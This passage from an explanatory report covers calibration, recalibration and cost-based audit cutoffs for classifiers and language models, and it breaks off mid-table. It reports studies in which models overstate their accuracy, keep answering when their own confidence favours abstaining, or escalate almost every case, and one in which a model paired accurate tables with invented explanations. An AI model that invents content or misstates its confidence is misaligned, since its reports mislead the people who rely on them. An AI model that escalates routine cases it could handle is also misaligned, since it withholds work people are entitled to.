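How much a better score could improve selection depends on why errors get through. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a real system with an imaginary one that releases every correct output before any wrong one. If the system's overall accuracy is $a$ and its coverage is $c$, the accuracy of the released outputs under this perfect ordering is

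$$\text{best accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

The selective-classification gap is the difference between the accuracy a perfect ordering would achieve at a given coverage and the real accuracy. The company's system is right on 96% of its 10,000 outputs, so it makes 400 errors. With 500 audits, coverage is 95%, and a perfect ordering would send all 400 errors to audit and release none. The company actually releases 255 errors among 9,500 outputs, a gap of 2.7 percentage points.

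That gap exists even though the score in the original example ranks the groups correctly. Half of the outputs in D are right and half are wrong, and the company has no information that distinguishes them. A deployer who attributed the whole gap to flaws in the score would be trying to make an improvement that may not be possible.

Rabanser and Papernot therefore derive an upper limit on the gap with five terms:

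$$\text{gap} \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}$$

The noise term covers errors that even the best possible model would make, and the model term covers how far the actual model falls short of the best one. The sampling term covers chance variation from measuring the gap on a limited number of outputs, and another term covers imperfect training and distribution shift. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by releasing the wrong outputs. It is the difference in accuracy between the outputs the system released and the same number of outputs with the highest true probability of being correct.

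In the billing and shipping example, the company releases 290 errors but would release 255 with the correct order, so the ranking term is 35 in 9,500, or about 0.37 percentage points. In the new-product example, the ranking term is 45 in 9,500, or about 0.47 points. The term thus includes both the loss from a wrong order and grouping loss, and it is zero when overconfidence is uniform.

Recalibration replaces scores with values closer to the observed error rates, usually without changing their order. When the order stays the same, a company that audits the same number of outputs will check the same ones as before, so the ranking term doesn't change even if the new probabilities are more accurate.

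Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method for neural networks, is a small exception. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before the conversion. This keeps the answers to any one input in the same order, but with three or more possible answers it can change how inputs rank by confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, the raw scores are −2, −3 and −3 for an input with one clearly leading answer, and 0, −0.1 and −3 for an input with two nearly tied answers. At a temperature of 1, the classifier's confidence is 57.6% on the first input and 51.2% on the second. At a temperature of 3, the order reverses, with 41.1% on the first and 42.8% on the second. Such reversals require unusual combinations of raw scores, and their effect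 on selection is small.

Tests on small photographs in 100 categories support this. For three neural networks of different sizes, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because the networks disagree more on difficult images, which changes how the images rank by confidence. In a short test of the language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling again improved calibration without reducing the gap, while combining five fine-tuned versions of the model improved calibration and reduced the gap.

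The same test also suggests that ranking is only part of the problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gap averaged over all coverage levels was 0.107 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.082 for one three times its size. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the most ambiguous quarter. A deployer whose outputs resemble the most ambiguous quarter may gain more from clearer questions or a stronger model than from a score that ranks outputs better.

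A deployer can test whether a better ranking is possible by training a second model to predict which outputs are wrong from the first model's confidence together with the input or the first model's internal state. If the second model predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the score is missing usable information. In the running example, the second model could learn that answers about the new product are risky. If the second model predicts errors no better than the score, either the ranking is already good or the second model lacked the data to improve it.

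### What each fault costs

The ranking term counts errors, but a fault that releases few extra errors can still waste many audits. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) measures faults by regret, the expected loss of a decision minus that of the best possible decision. It splits regret into two parts. Calibration regret is what the company would save by replacing each score with the true share of wrong outputs at that score. Grouping regret is the additional amount it would save if it knew each output's own error probability.

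The calibration part has an exact formula. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of wrong outputs at some score and $t^*$ the correct cutoff, here 5%. The regret for each output with that score is

$$R_{\text{cal}} = \begin{cases} c_E\,|\bar p - t^*| & \text{if } \bar p \text{ would lead to the opposite decision} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With uniform overconfidence, the company wrongly releases group C, so the regret is $100 × (0.15 − 0.05) = $10 for each of 800 outputs, or $8,000 a day. The other groups add no regret, even though group D has the largest gap between reported and true probabilities.

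Grouping regret has no such formula because it depends on the error probabilities of individual outputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give limits for it that use only the variance $V$ of these probabilities among outputs with the same score. When $\bar p$ is below the cutoff, the limits are

$$c_E\left[V - \bar p\,(t^* - \bar p)\right]_+ \;\le\; R_{\text{group}} \;\le\; \frac{c_E}{2}\left(\sqrt{V + (t^* - \bar p)^2} - (t^* - \bar p)\right),$$

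where the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. The subtracted product on the left is the largest variance that can be harmless. It arises if some outputs have an error probability of zero and the rest are exactly at the cutoff, so that releasing all of them is still a best decision.

In the new-product example, the variance within group A is 0.0059 and the harmless variance is 0.0004. The limits are $0.55 and $2.33 per output, or $3,300 and about $14,000 a day, and the true regret of $5,500 lies between them. The lower limit alone would justify an investigation. The upper limit is uninformative, because the regret can't exceed the $6,000 that all the errors in A cost together. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate grouping regret by the midpoint of the limits, which here is about $8,600 and therefore also too high. They prove that the upper limit is attainable when the cutoff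 is 50%, but cutoffs for audits are usually much lower.

Miscalibration is most expensive when it causes a wrong decision about a group whose error rate is far from the 5% cutoff. A wrong decision costs only $1 per output in group B, because its 4% error rate is close to the cutoff, but $10 in C and $45 in D.

Grouping loss matters most near the cutoff. Suppose half of the outputs in group B have an error probability of 1% and half have one of 7%. The average is still 4%, so the company releases them all, but auditing the riskier half would save $2 on each of 1,500 outputs, or $3,000 a day. The same spread in group C, with half at 12% and half at 18%, would cost nothing because the company should audit both halves anyway. Far from the cutoff, only a much larger spread causes a loss, as in group A.

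Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these estimates on hate speech detection, using six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 cutoffs between 1% and 99%. Estimated calibration regret explained 88% of the variation in how much a standard recalibration method improved decisions. Common measures of calibration error, including expected calibration error, explained very little of it. Estimated grouping regret explained about half of the variation in what more thorough methods, such as retraining the model's last layer, added beyond recalibration. Accuracy, AUROC and calibration error explained at most a tenth. A company deciding whether to pay for such work would therefore learn much more from an estimate of regret at its own cutoff than from a general score for calibration or ranking.

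### Recalibrating the scores

To recalibrate its scores, the company replaces each reported probability with the error rate among past outputs that had the same score and a known verdict. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that applying the 5% cutoff to recalibrated scores gives the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses only the score. With uniform overconfidence, recalibration recovers the full $8,000 a day.

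*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) uses this approach to identify diatoms, which are single-celled algae. The classifier's raw scores are first rescaled so that the confidence threshold can be interpreted reliably, and any specimen below the threshold goes to a taxonomist. Rescaling doesn't change the predicted species, so overall accuracy stays the same.

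Correcting the scores works less well when they are in the wrong order. Isotonic regression, a standard method, fits a curve on which the corrected error probability never falls as the reported one rises. In the billing and shipping example, the true error rate drops from 15% to 4% as the reported probability rises from 3.75% to 4%. Isotonic regression can't fit that drop, so it combines the two sets of outputs and assigns them their average error rate of 6.3%. The company then audits both, at a total cost of $24,500, the same as with the best single cutoff. A more flexible curve could separate them, but only if the company had enough verdicts to distinguish scores a quarter of a percentage point apart.

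Recalibration can even make a ranking worse. Histogram binning sorts scores into a few ranges and gives every output in a range the same probability. If it merged groups C and D, all 1,000 outputs would get a well-calibrated error probability of 22%. All of them would still exceed the 5% audit threshold, but a company that could audit only 500 would have to pick them at random and would catch about 110 errors instead of 145. A company with a fixed budget should therefore use the original scores to rank outputs within each range.

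Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* that better calibration in medical models did not come with better selection of the cases to pass on. They trained models to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays, and measured how well a model distinguished patients with and without a condition as it passed on more of its uncertain cases.

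| Version of the model | Expected calibration error (percentage points) | Selective AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.08 | 0.705 |
| With temperature scaling | 1.97 | 0.705 |
| With more weight on rare conditions in training | 4.88 | 0.764 |

Temperature scaling slightly improved calibration but had no effect on selection, as expected, because it can't change the order of yes-or-no predictions. Reweighting more than doubled the calibration error but gave the best selection. Results varied widely between conditions, and Lechuga López and colleagues found that the gains from reweighting were rarely statistically significant. The table therefore shows that calibration and selection can diverge, but not that reweighting reliably improves selection.

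Correcting grouping loss requires information beyond the score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose dividing the inputs into regions and recalibrating separately in each one. If one region contained the answers about the new product, recalibration would raise their estimated error probability from 1% to 60%, and the company would audit them. Setting separate thresholds for billing and shipping works the same way. Using more regions can separate more of the risky outputs from safe ones, but with too many, each region has too few verdicts to give a reliable error rate.

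In the hate-speech tests, isotonic regression improved decisions more than newer, more complicated recalibration methods did, and took less than a tenth of the computing time. Recalibrating each region separately improved decisions somewhat further. Retraining the last layer, or training a new model on both the inputs and the old model's scores, improved them more, but one version of the new-model approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. A company should start with simple recalibration. If substantial regret remains, it should look for new information about its outputs instead of refining the recalibration curve.

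### Setting the cutoff from audited outputs

The company can also leave the scores as they are and move the cutoff. It sorts audited outputs by score and finds the point at which 5% of them are wrong. With uniform overconfidence, that point is a reported probability of 1.25%, and any cutoff between 1% and 3.75% selects the right groups. Moving the cutoff needs the same data as recalibration, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the two are equivalent whenever the true error rate never falls as the reported one rises. But the company can reuse recalibrated scores if its costs change. If an error came to cost $150, it would apply a cutoff of 3.3% to the recalibrated scores, whereas it would have to tune the cutoff on the original scores again.

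The number of audits needed depends on how close a group's error rate is to the cutoff. A hundred audits in group C would find about 15 errors, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 23%, so the company would know that C is above the cutoff. Showing that group B is below it would take about 1,500 audits, because B's 4% error rate is so close to the 5% cutoff. But a wrong decision about B costs only $1 per output, so the company can tolerate some doubt.

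Targeted audits alone are not enough here either, because audits of D don't test the scores in C. They would show that D's reported error probabilities were too low by a factor of four, and applying that factor everywhere would give exactly the right cutoff in this example. But if the scores in C were correct and 3.75% of its outputs were wrong, each audit there would lose $1.25 on average.

A deployer may prefer to cap the selective risk, for instance at 2%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows how to choose the cutoff directly from labelled data. Every released error counts as 1, every released correct output as 0 and every audited output as 0.02. The selective risk is at most 2% exactly when the average of these numbers is at most 0.02. In the running example, auditing C and D gives an average of (180 + 1,000 × 0.02)/10,000 = 0.02, so the policy just meets the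 target.

Selective risk can rise or fall as the cutoff increases, whereas simpler guarantees require it to move in only one direction. The paper's guarantee relies instead on stability, meaning that no single labelled output has much influence on the chosen cutoff. It does not require calibrated scores, but it covers only the average error rate among released outputs, so the 100 risky answers in group A could still be released.

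Some experiments support setting cutoffs from data. Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, compared Chow's rule with one that takes its two thresholds from the ROC curve. They concluded from experiments with two-class classifiers that Chow's rule is inappropriate when the probability estimates are unreliable.

### A cutoff for the worst case

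Sometimes a company has no verdicts on its own outputs but can put a limit on how far the scores are likely to be off. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, show how to choose a cutoff in this case. For each possible cutoff, they find the largest regret, relative to the best fixed cutoff in hindsight, across all sets of scores and true error rates within the limit. They then choose the cutoff with the smallest such regret.

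Let $\alpha$ be the limit on the calibration error. If it applies to the gap at every score, the best cutoff is

$$\hat t_{\max} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t^* \le \alpha/2 \\ 2t^* - \alpha & \text{if } \alpha/2 \le t^* \le \alpha \\ t^* & \text{if } \alpha \le t^* \le 1-\alpha \\ 2t^* - (1-\alpha) & \text{if } 1-\alpha \le t^* \le 1-\alpha/2 \\ 1 & \text{if } t^* \ge 1-\alpha/2 \end{cases}$$

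If it applies only to the expected calibration error, the average gap, and the score has $m$ steps between 0 and 1, the best cutoff is

$$\hat t_{\text{avg}} = \begin{cases} \max\{1/m,\; 1 + \alpha - \alpha/t^*\} & \text{if } t^* < \alpha \\ t^* & \text{if } \alpha < t^* < 1-\alpha \\ \min\{1,\; \alpha t^*/(1-t^*)\} & \text{if } t^* > 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

Rothblum and Yona also use a 5% threshold as an example, for a case where acting on a real problem does 19 times as much good as acting needlessly does harm. The running example has the same ratio, since auditing a wrong output saves a net $95 and auditing a correct one wastes $5.

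| Limit on the calibration error | Cutoff if the limit applies at every score | Cutoff if it applies to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 5 points | 5% | 5% |
| 5.2 points | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 6 points | 4% | audit nearly everything |
| 8 points | 2% | audit nearly everything |
| 10 points or more | audit everything | audit nearly everything |

Suppose the reported error probability can be off by up to 8 percentage points at every score. Outputs reported just above 2% might never be wrong, so auditing each one would waste $5. Outputs reported just below 2% might be wrong 10% of the time, so releasing each one would cost $10 on average and save a $5 audit, a net loss of $5. These possible losses are equal at 2%, so moving the cutoff in either direction would make one of them larger. If the limit is 5 points or less, the possible losses on either side of the original cutoff are already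 equal.

A limit on the average error is weaker because the whole error may fall on a few outputs. With an average error of about 5.3 points, one output in 19 could have a reported error probability of zero and still be certain to be wrong. Releasing those outputs would lose a net $95 on each, or $5 per output overall. The company would waste the same amount if it audited everything and found no errors, so releasing outputs no longer has a better worst case than auditing them all.

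This protection can be expensive if the scores are better than the company feared. If the scores are correct, a 2% cutoff would add group B to the audits and cost an extra $3,000 a day. A 10-point limit would lead the company to audit everything for $50,000, which is $10,000 more than auditing nothing. The formulas don't use what the company knows about its overall error rate.

Rothblum and Yona tested both versions on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The cutoff for the largest error often made decisions worse. The largest errors occurred among the few high-risk patients, but allowing for errors of that size also changed decisions about low-risk patients, for whom the model was useful. The cutoff for the average error improved decisions slightly. It helped more when the model was trained on few patients, and did harm when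 the model was trained on many but the researchers still allowed for a large error.

In the running example, both versions can be far off when the scores are uniformly overconfident. The average error is then only 3 points, so the cutoff based on it stays at 5%, and the company keeps losing $31,000 a day. The largest error is 37.5 points, so the version based on it has the company audit everything for $50,000. From a hundred audits in group C, costing $500, the company would learn to audit C and D for $23,000.

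## How well language models' confidence predicts their errors

A language model that estimates its own uncertainty well could apply Chow's rule itself, by acting when it is confident enough and otherwise passing the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight models from four families make this choice. The models differed widely, and neither size nor family predicted the differences.

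### Where models set their own threshold

The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, or whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic. After each prediction, the model either implemented it or escalated the case to a human. The prompt usually included an accuracy signal, such as lenders' 91% approval rate for applicants with credit scores above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated what they call each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases.

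This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the largest Qwen3.5 model and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning they would escalate most cases even if the prediction were certain to be right. The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But under Chow's rule, a threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as an escalation, and one of 91% if it costs about 11 times as much. A company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would change the cost ratio implied by its escalations from about 2 to about 11 without deciding to. In the running example, an error costs 20 times as much as an audit, so the right threshold is 95%.

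The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated cases without the accuracy signal. If a model escalated 30% of its cases without the signal, and had also escalated 30% when the signal was 85%, they took 85% as its estimate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the estimate was higher than the true accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average estimate (80%) was close to its average accuracy (78%) because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

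The method is indirect and assumes that a model treats its own belief like a figure in the prompt. Some models' escalation rates both rose and fell as the signal increased, so one rate could match several accuracies.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the thresholds. They told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold, and counted how often each model made the right choice.

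| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning the Qwen model worked better still. The training examples showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training.

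Without the signal, however, its score fell from 100% to about 84%. The model did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold lies at the edge of that range, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply Chow's rule to a known error probability, not to estimate one. In the running example, a model that assumed an accuracy of 75% to 85% for every output would send all 10,000 to audit, costing $50,000 a day.

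### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

A model can also state a useful confidence and then fail to act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions that they could answer or decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining earned nothing. With a confidence of $c$, answering is worthwhile when

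$$c - (1-c)\,\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is Chow's rule again, because an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores $1+\lambda$ less. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty $\lambda$ is 10, and at least 99% when $\lambda$ is 100.

The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions from many academic subjects). The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

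Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. This helps an audit because the deployer can apply its own cutoff to the score. When Wang and colleagues did this with the formula above, every model's result improved. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score (divided by $1+\lambda$ to make penalties comparable) rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

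All ten averages were still negative, though, so applying a cost threshold to raw confidence did worse on these questions than abstaining on every one, which would have scored zero. The threshold did better on GPQA Diamond, where most of the models were much better calibrated. GPT-5-mini's average score there, across all penalties, rose from 0.25 to 0.32.

Penalties did not affect GPT-5-mini's decisions in Wang and colleagues' study, but costs did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's. One likely reason is that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the model an accuracy figure and asked about escalation in a separate step, so it only had to compare costs. Wang and colleagues required it to estimate its own accuracy and act on that estimate while answering a hard question.

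Some newer models decline to answer more readily. The testing firm Signal65 reports that Claude Fable 5.1 invented an answer to 0.7% of questions whose answers were not in the supplied documents, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Noticing that a document lacks the answer is easier than weighing a 7% chance of error against the penalty for being wrong, so these figures don't show that the newer models would respond to penalties.

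### Calibration on easier and harder questions

The same model can be well calibrated on one set of questions and badly calibrated on another. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the model's calibration error is 46. The leaderboard uses root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than a plain average does, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

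The hardest test used open research problems. In August, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each and then attempted them all. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. By its own estimates, the model would solve about 54 of these. It solved 9, each with a computer-checked proof or counterexample.

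| Model | Questions | Correct | Calibration error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *ConfidenceBench* | 83% | 9 |
| GPT-5 | *ConfidenceBench* | 77% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *ConfidenceBench* | 76% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | HLE | 34% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | HLE | 32% | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 10% | 51 |

Calibration on HLE has improved since the test appeared in early 2025, when models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80. On 24 November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 55% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39. The next two models were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51, so a deployer could not have judged their calibration from accuracy alone.

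Some of the remaining error may come from wrong answers in the test's answer key. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one appears overconfident. The test's makers have since been correcting and replacing questions.

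### How well the scores rank errors

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence scores distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In April 2025, Scale AI compared models' stated confidence on HLE with random numbers. OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34, and random confidence would have given it 36. Since most models were usually wrong on this test, a model could lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence on everything.

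Conversely, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts were far too high but still informative about which conjectures it would solve.

| Stated probability of success | Problems | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.91. Some of the solved problems were closely related, so they provide less evidence than nine independent successes would. The model made its forecasts before attempting the problems, whereas an audit would normally use a score given after the answer.

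A deployer who set a threshold to release every attempt with a stated probability of success of at least 80% would have released nine attempts, six of which failed. Using the forecasts only to rank the attempts would have worked better, because the model solved 24% of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% and 7% of the rest.

How well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones also varies by model. Wang and colleagues measured this by removing the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers at each step. If confidence carried no information, this average would equal the model's overall accuracy. On HLE, Gemini 3 Flash had an overall accuracy of about 39% and an average of 53%. GPT-4.1 mini had an overall accuracy of about 7% and an average of 5%, so its confidence gave no useful ranking.

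*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predict from the facts of 200 cases whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The models' raw probabilities had calibration errors of 16 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Saka then used cases with known outcomes to decide which predictions were too uncertain to stand without human review. This sent 49% of Opus's cases and 41% of GPT-5.5's to review, and each selection contained about 68% of the model's errors. Random selection would have caught 49% and 41% of the errors, so the models' probabilities helped, but about a third of the errors were still left unreviewed.

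### What post-training does to calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This training rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, so it encourages calibration. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that this further training made its calibration worse.

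Language models' confidence may remain a poor predictor of their errors for several reasons. Models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Training on human preferences can also make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user. And most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores rewards guessing.

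Recent results on calibration are mixed, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense expect standard training to keep degrading it. On *ConfidenceBench*, the calibration error fell from 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11 for Sonnet 4.5 and 10 for Sonnet 4.6. For Google's Gemini Pro models, it fell from 20 in version 2.5 to 9 in version 3.1. All of these models have been through post-training, so post-training doesn't always leave calibration poor. But newer models can still be poorly calibrated, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has an error of 34 points.

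Reasoning before answering also seems to improve calibration. In Wang and colleagues' tests on HLE, the version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length had a calibration error of 47 points, compared with 74 for the ordinary version. The reasoning version stated lower confidence and was right more often. The researchers didn't test any of these models before post-training, so their results can't show how much of the remaining overconfidence post-training causes.

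### Confident errors after recalibration

Recalibration clearly helped in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026), where four small open models sorted reports of violence and unrest in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The models were overconfident. In Cameroon, for example, Llama had about a 15% chance of being right whenever its confidence score was below 80%.

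Isotonic regression reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, by 27.7% in Cameroon and 17.2% in Nigeria. Temperature scaling reduced it by less than 0.001. A single temperature can't correct scores that are far too high in one range and roughly right in another.

Even after isotonic regression, Gemma and Mistral were right on 94% and 95% of the reports they scored at 90% confidence or more in Nigeria, but on only 80% and 81% of such reports in Cameroon. A company that used 90% as its cutoff and assumed an error rate of at most 10% above it would have seen about twice that rate in Cameroon.

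Muki and Owolabi report each model's accuracy both overall and above the 90% confidence cutoff, so we can calculate what share of its errors a 90% threshold would not send to audit.

| Model and type of score | Country | Reports scored 90% or more | Share of all errors among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, temperature scaling | Nigeria | 84% | 70% |
| Llama, temperature scaling | Cameroon | 64% | 59% |
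| Olmo, raw | Nigeria | 51% | 29% |
| Olmo, raw | Cameroon | 45% | 24% |
| Mistral, isotonic | Nigeria | 56% | 15% |
| Mistral, isotonic | Cameroon | 53% | 33% |
| Gemma, isotonic | Nigeria | 39% | 10% |
| Gemma, isotonic | Cameroon | 28% | 13% |

If errors were spread evenly, the last two columns would be equal. They are fairly close for Llama, so its confidence predicts its errors poorly. Confidence seems to predict errors much better for Mistral and Gemma, but we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to recalibration, because the models differ too.

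These models are far smaller than the ones companies use for most difficult work, but confident errors also occur in frontier models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six frontier models in September as agents that search a folder of financial documents, asking each model 41 questions three times. With the full folder, including irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 26 wrong answers and stated a confidence of 90 or more on about 22 of them. A threshold at 90 would therefore have sent only about 4 of the 26 to audit. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were few questions and some of Sánchez's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader judged the answers.

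### Long outputs and tasks with many steps

So far, each output has been a single answer that is either right or wrong. A long report contains many claims, and even perfectly calibrated scores for the claims don't determine the probability that the whole report is correct. If claim $i$ is correct with probability $q_i$, the probability that the report contains no error can lie anywhere in the range

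$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-q_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{no error}) \;\le\; \min_i q_i.$$

If 100 claims are each 99% likely to be correct, the probability that all of them are correct can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if the claims all depend on the same source and are right or wrong together, and about 37% if their errors are independent.

Wrong assumptions about dependence can make a combined score much worse. Saka combined the scores for about 25 paragraphs per legal case using a formula that treats each paragraph as independent evidence. The formula gave 96% of the cases a probability of zero, and its AUROC for telling violations from other cases was 0.68, compared with 0.83 for a plain average of the same scores.

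A deployer can avoid part of the problem by estimating the expected loss instead of the probability of any error. If each wrong claim does its own damage and the damages add up, the expected loss from a report is

$$\sum_i (1-q_i)\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of an error in claim $i$. This sum is correct whether or not the errors are independent, and the deployer can compare it with the price of an audit, as in the general form of Chow's theory. It does not work if the claims interact, for instance if one wrong figure makes the whole recommendation useless.

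The deployer must also decide what counts as a claim and how to score it, since token probabilities depend on the exact wording. A single score for the whole report can hide differences within it. Sánchez describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. He therefore recommends tracing each claim to the document that supports it, so an auditor can check each one separately.

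Errors are also harder to predict for agents, because the probability of an error changes during the task. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, and repairs none of its mistakes, it finishes without an error about 82% of the time. If it repairs half of them, the figure rises to about 90%. A confidence score given at the first step has to account for these repairs, while a score given at the end may come after an irreversible action.

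In Sánchez's test, accuracy generally fell as questions required more linked look-ups. With the full folder, the six models answered 92% to 100% of two-look-up questions correctly, but 38% to 71% of those with five. A deployer could use the number of look-ups to help rank outputs for audit, even if the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect it. For actions that can't be undone, the useful number is the expected loss from the next action, calculated before the agent takes it.

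### Choosing a cutoff for these scores

Language models' confidence scores for short answers are often too high by tens of percentage points on hard questions, but many still rank wrong answers below correct ones more often than chance would. For these answers, the evidence supports auditing the least confident ones up to a fixed budget better than it supports applying a cost threshold to raw confidence.

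Confidence scores can save money even if they are only modestly good at ranking outputs by their chance of error. Suppose that the scores in the running example had an AUROC of 0.714, the figure for the conjectures, and that the scores of correct and wrong outputs followed bell curves of equal width. With 500 audits a day, the company would catch about 73 errors, compared with 20 by random selection and 145 with the original four groups. The audits would cost $2,500 and prevent about $7,300 of losses.

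The company can reasonably use a cost threshold once it has recalibrated the scores on verdicts from the same model and kind of task. Recalibration rarely changes the ranking of outputs, so it mainly helps the company decide how many audits to pay for. The results from Cameroon suggest that the company should also check the error rate just above the cutoff, using outputs left out of the recalibration.

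Agents' stated confidence in their final answers does not yet support either rule. If a model is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, using a budget cutoff on its score to choose outputs for audit is hardly better than choosing them at random. The company could instead rank these outputs by type of action or number of steps. It also should not let the model choose which outputs to audit, since the models Wang and colleagues tested kept answering when abstaining was the better choice given their stated confidence.

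The company can test a score before relying on it. With verdicts on 50 wrong outputs and 50 correct ones, an AUROC of 0.71 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.81, which excludes 0.5, the AUROC of a random ranking. At an error rate of 4%, finding 50 errors by random selection would take about 1,250 audits and cost $6,250. Correcting those errors would save $5,000, so the test's net cost would be about $1,250.

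## Whether a threshold holds when the deployment changes

A company recalibrates its scores on last month's outputs but applies the recalibration to next month's. By then its customers may be asking about other things, or the company may have switched to a new model. The harm from such a distribution shift depends on whether it changes the mix of cases, how often a given kind of case goes wrong, or the kinds of case themselves.

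### What each kind of change costs

The table shows the running example under some invented changes. The scores stay the same, and auditors again find and correct every error. The last two columns give the loss the company could avoid if it knew about the change.

| Change | Kind of change | Avoidable daily loss with a 5% cost threshold | Avoidable daily loss with 500 audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
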